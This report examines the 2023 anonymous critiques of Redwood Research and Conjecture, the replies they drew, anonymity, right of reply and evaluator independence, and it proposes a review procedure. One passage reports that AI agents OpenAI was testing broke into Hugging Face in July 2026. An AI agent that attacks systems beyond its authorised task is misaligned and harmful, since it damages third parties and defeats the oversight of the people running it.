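Redwood had seen a draft, and its chief executive replied in the comments. He agreed that Redwood had produced too little research and called its rapid growth an unforced error that two people at Open Philanthropy had warned him about. He denied that Redwood had misunderstood the field before starting the failed project, saying its staff had read the literature and consulted experts. He also thought the critics had picked the wrong paper as Redwood's best.

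Readers noticed that he hadn't answered the points about senior staff and conflicts of interest. One asked whether Redwood had dismissed people after personal difficulties. Another wrote that they had learned from an automated email that their contract had ended early, but later added that this had been a communication problem.

An academic who advised Redwood objected to Omega's method of evaluating it. He thought the method would make any ambitious research programme look bad in its early years, because a failure always seems obvious afterwards. People had told him that many of his own most successful projects would fail. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but taken too long to see that its approach wasn't working. He partly supported Omega's criticism, saying that some of the delay came from not knowing the literature. He also rated one of Redwood's leaders far more highly than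 Omega had. Omega replied that some of its contributors had changed their minds about that person.

Other readers corrected factual errors. The post had claimed that Open Philanthropy gave Redwood far more than any other nonprofit laboratory. One reader pointed out that OpenAI had received $30 million in 2017, when it was still a nonprofit. The critics hadn't known this and added it to the post. They also removed a complaint about behaviour at the office after learning that the incident had happened elsewhere. They logged these changes with dates, and made most of them within a day or two of publication.

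The critics spent at least 50 hours on the post and still made these mistakes. They said that with more time they would have shown the final version to a few readers outside Redwood, who might have caught some of the mistakes.

### The Conjecture critique

Omega's *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) was much harsher on Conjecture. The company had grown from four people to at least 22 in about a year. The critics thought its published research was poor and that it had hired too many people before finding a promising direction. They doubted it had a plan for resisting investors who put profit before safety. They advised most people to work elsewhere and funders to withhold money until it dealt with their concerns.

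The most serious allegation was that Conjecture misrepresented itself. The critics had heard that it expressed more interest in products to investors than to safety funders. They also alleged that it exaggerated its standing when it talked to governments. Their sources wanted to remain confidential, so the critics published few details and accepted that Conjecture would find it hard to respond.

Conjecture called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not". The critics made several minor changes to the draft, published Conjecture's reply and rejected some of the reply's main claims.

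A reader asked Omega whether they had spoken to the investors. Omega replied that some of their sources had, while others had talked to Conjecture's leaders. So at least part of the evidence was second-hand. Omega said readers could reasonably discount the claim, but kept their advice about jobs and funding. In answer to another question, they narrowed their statement that Conjecture's staff weren't experts, saying they meant less expert than researchers at several better-known organisations.

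Several readers thought it unfair to judge Conjecture by its early output, since it was a young company looking for rare, large successes. The critics asked how else anyone could judge it, and how much money would have to go into it before readers expected results. They would have counted a rigorous negative result as a success, but thought Conjecture's posts rarely tested an idea thoroughly enough to produce one.

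### What happened to Redwood

Redwood later became a leading group in AI control, research on how to use untrustworthy AI systems safely. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Redwood and METR published reports on the attack alongside OpenAI's own.

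A junior researcher who turned down Redwood in 2023 because of the critique may therefore have missed a good job. But this doesn't show that the critics were wrong. They wrote that Redwood had serious flaws and that they were cautiously optimistic about its future, and almost any later record would fit both statements. Redwood's chief executive was also trying to fix some of the problems they described, so its success might be partly due to changes the critics had wanted.

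We also can't tell from the later work whether Redwood spent its first $14 million well. A cheaper organisation might have reached the same point sooner, or the early failures might have taught Redwood's staff what they needed to know. The report on Hugging Face is a sign of trust in Redwood's expertise, but it doesn't measure how much good Redwood has done per dollar.

The critics could have made their judgement easier to test by adding a forecast, such as a 20% chance that at least two AI companies would use a method from Redwood by the end of 2026.

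### Anonymous critics

Omega thought that signing the posts would be professionally unwise because one of the organisations they were criticising had close ties to the field's largest funder. They acknowledged the drawback of anonymity, telling readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

Another anonymous poster responded to this admission by arguing that if the critics might gain from the posts, readers needed to know how, and whether the critics were competent to judge research. The poster also thought that anyone acting in bad faith would behave much as the critics had. A reader replied that if someone felt the need to hide their name just to criticise anonymous critics, the fear of consequences must be widespread.

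How much an author's identity matters depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Does it matter who the author is? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood received about $21 million | Mostly published grants | Hardly, because anyone can check |
| Its research was disappointing for the money | The authors' opinion of its papers | Somewhat, because they may lack expertise or work for a rival |
| Conjecture misrepresented itself to investors | Confidential and partly second-hand reports | A great deal, because readers have to trust the authors |

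Anonymous authors can make a strong case from public documents, but they need other support for private allegations. The anonymous poster suggested that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations check critics' credentials, funding and interests. The panel could publish a short statement saying, for example, that it knows who the authors are, that one of them is an experienced researcher, and that none works for a competitor. It could also confirm that three complaints came from three different people, rather than from one person whose story the authors heard three times.

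This arrangement protects critics only if they trust the panel, and in a small field even a short description might identify someone. A critic who decides not to use it can still publish, but should leave out allegations that nobody else can check.

The response was hard on the critics even though they were anonymous. In a personal note, one of the Omega authors described taking the negative feedback badly, especially comments suggesting that they had meant to mislead people. Under *Omega's Shortform*, a reader who strongly disagreed with both critiques thanked the critics and offered to help with future ones. The critics had also announced a critique of Anthropic, but it doesn't seem to have appeared.

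### Showing the draft to its subject

A *right of reply* lets the subject of a criticism see it before publication and have an answer published with it. In *Run Posts By Orgs*, published the same week as the Redwood critique, Jeff Kaufman (2023) argued that critics should normally give organisations this chance. Without warning, an organisation's staff must either drop their other work to answer in a hurry or reply later, when many people who read the criticism will never see the reply.

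Kaufman thought a week was usually enough. The critic doesn't have to accept changes or discuss the draft in private, and can refuse repeated requests for more time. He later added an exception for critics who fear retaliation or have had a bad experience with the organisation. He admitted that a few good posts would never be published because of his rule, since some people lose the motivation to publish if they have to wait.

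One commenter on *Run Posts By Orgs* thought the drawbacks of showing drafts to organisations would be much greater. People who feel an organisation has mistreated them may stay silent rather than contact it, and may be too afraid to admit their fear. If showing drafts became the rule, readers would suspect the motives of anyone who hadn't done it. The commenter guessed that such a rule would have raised the chance of two valuable critiques appearing a year late, or never, by about 40%. Kaufman's exception helps only if critics can use it without giving their reasons in public.

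Another reader asked whether favourable posts should go to an organisation's biggest critics before publication. Kaufman liked the idea but didn't know how to find critics he could trust with a draft. The question matters for donors because an organisation will correct a review that is too harsh but has little reason to correct one that is too favourable.

Other objections are about what happens after the critic sends the draft. *Request for guidance*, a post by people who review charities, says they avoided showing charities their reviews partly because meeting with staff might unconsciously bias them. They were more open to sending an email. *Productive criticism*, a guide to sharing drafts, warns that critics can get drawn into a long exchange and never publish. Both problems come from negotiating over the draft, which Kaufman's version doesn't require.

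Data Colada (2019), a blog that examines other researchers' work, has a policy much like Kaufman's. It shares a draft with those researchers seven days before publication, asks what to change, and links to any response at the end of the post.

The rule also needs a limit, because otherwise anyone who disagreed with a paper would have to give a week's notice. *Poll advance notice of critical posts* applies it only to criticism that could seriously damage a reputation if people read it without a response, and exempts replies to something the organisation has recently published. Under this definition, both of the 2023 critiques required notice, but a comment on a new Redwood paper would not require it.

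### Who can be independent?

The Constellation office shows how hard it is for evaluators in this field to be independent. In 2023 it housed staff from Open Philanthropy, which funded Redwood, and from OpenAI, whose agents Redwood reported on three years later. These connections don't mean that the report was biased, but a donor who wanted evaluators with no connection to any of these organisations would have to exclude many of the people who know the subject best.

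One reader defended Open Philanthropy's seat on Redwood's board by pointing out that investors often take board seats to oversee their money. That is a good reason for a funder to have a seat, but a board member shares responsibility for the organisation's decisions, so other donors should give less weight to that funder's opinion of the organisation.

Excluding everyone with a connection would also lose information. The academic who advised Redwood had an obvious interest in defending it, yet he knew why the project had failed and gave evidence both for and against Redwood. An evaluator could interview people like him but leave the scoring to others. No one should score an organisation if, in the past three years, say, they have worked for it, lived with or dated its staff, or competed with it for a grant.

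The evaluator's independence also depends on who funds it. If one funder pays for the evaluations and also funds most of the organisations being evaluated, a harsh verdict can embarrass that funder. Several donors could reduce this problem by paying for three years in advance, so that none could withdraw funding after a verdict they disliked.

### Evaluating the evaluators

Donors who can't assess research groups can at least ask whether anyone has checked the evaluators who do. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* describes how its researchers carry out such a check. They start with a general list of questions and use the answers to find the few questions their decision depends on. They show these questions to the evaluator and to outside experts, then investigate until they can justify a decision. In 2025 this took about 20 researcher-days per evaluator, including planning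 and correspondence.

That year it checked GiveWell's work on one top charity and two grants, and kept GiveWell on its list. It decided not to rely yet on the Happier Lives Institute, which recommends charities for how much they improve people's lives. It emphasised that the charities might be excellent and that its doubts were about how reliably the institute chose them. A reviewer of a research group could likewise distinguish a bad agenda from one the group hasn't yet shown to be good.

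Its evidence on AI safety funds is older. In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) recommended Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund after reading public statements and some private documents, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants. Giving What We Can planned to put half of its own catastrophic risk fund into Longview's.

The evaluator also recommended the Long-Term Future Fund, but with serious reservations. The evaluator had conflicts of interest, little expertise and limited access to information, partly because the fund had not been designed for outside evaluation. It knew of no clearly better choice for donors who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks. A donor who saw only the recommendation might have thought that the fund had passed a demanding test.

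*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* still lists the 2023 reports as the latest on both funds and mentions plans for new evaluations in 2026. Both funds closed that year. Giving What We Can approached eight evaluators who work on catastrophic risks, but could not complete the several evaluations it wanted. It therefore still has not given donors a verdict on the Transformative AI Fund.

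### What a fair evaluation costs

Omega spent at least 50 hours on the Redwood post and another ten answering comments, and thought the total was probably an underestimate. A fairer process would take longer. Suppose two independent scorers spend 15 hours each, a panel spends ten hours checking interests and sources, the organisation spends 20 hours on its reply, and someone spends ten hours on an update a year later. That makes 130 hours, a little less than Giving What We Can's 20 days, and costs $13,000 at $100 an hour.

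Evaluating 50 organisations would take 6,500 hours, or about a year's work for four people, and would cost $650,000. That cost is less than 0.05% of the $1.8 billion that eleven funders expected to give in 2026, so money is not the main obstacle, though finding four suitable people might be.

The same process would be too much for a very small group. Twenty hours is a quarter of a week's work for a team of two, and $13,000 is over 4% of a $300,000 budget. An evaluator could reserve full reviews for groups with budgets of at least $1 million a year and give smaller groups a shorter review without a score.

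### A publication procedure

The 2023 authors shared drafts, published Conjecture's reply and logged their corrections. An evaluator could build on this with the following steps, each of which addresses an objection to public criticism.

1. Publish the rule for choosing organisations, such as every group above $1 million a year in random order. This answers the suspicion that the evaluator picked a target out of dislike.
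2. Ask the organisation what it is trying to achieve and when it expects results, before reading its work. The evaluator can then judge a long, risky project by the progress it promised, which answers the objection that early reviews punish ambition.
3. Have a panel check the authors' interests and publish a summary, even if the authors stay anonymous. Readers can then judge possible bias without learning anyone's name.
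4. Mark each important claim as a public fact, a source's report or the authors' opinion. A serious allegation needs two independent first-hand sources, and the panel must confirm that they exist. This answers the charge of spreading gossip.
5. Send the draft to the organisation seven days before publication, without details that could identify a source. The organisation can correct facts and write a reply, but can't veto the review, and can delay it only once, by a week. This answers complaints about surprise attacks and protects the evaluator from endless negotiation.
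6. Send the same draft to an informed sceptic of the organisation, who agrees to keep it confidential. This answers the objection that only organisations get to correct mistakes, and only the mistakes that hurt them.
7. If a critic or source fears retaliation, let the panel contact the organisation for them or approve publication without notice. The review says only that the panel agreed. Frightened people then don't have to explain their fear in public.
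8. Put the organisation's reply on the same page, with a link at the top. This helps readers who would never come back for a later answer.
9. Date every correction, include at least one forecast that outsiders can check, and review the verdict after a year. If nobody has time for the update, mark the verdict as out of date, so that an organisation that has fixed its problems doesn't have to live with an old judgement.
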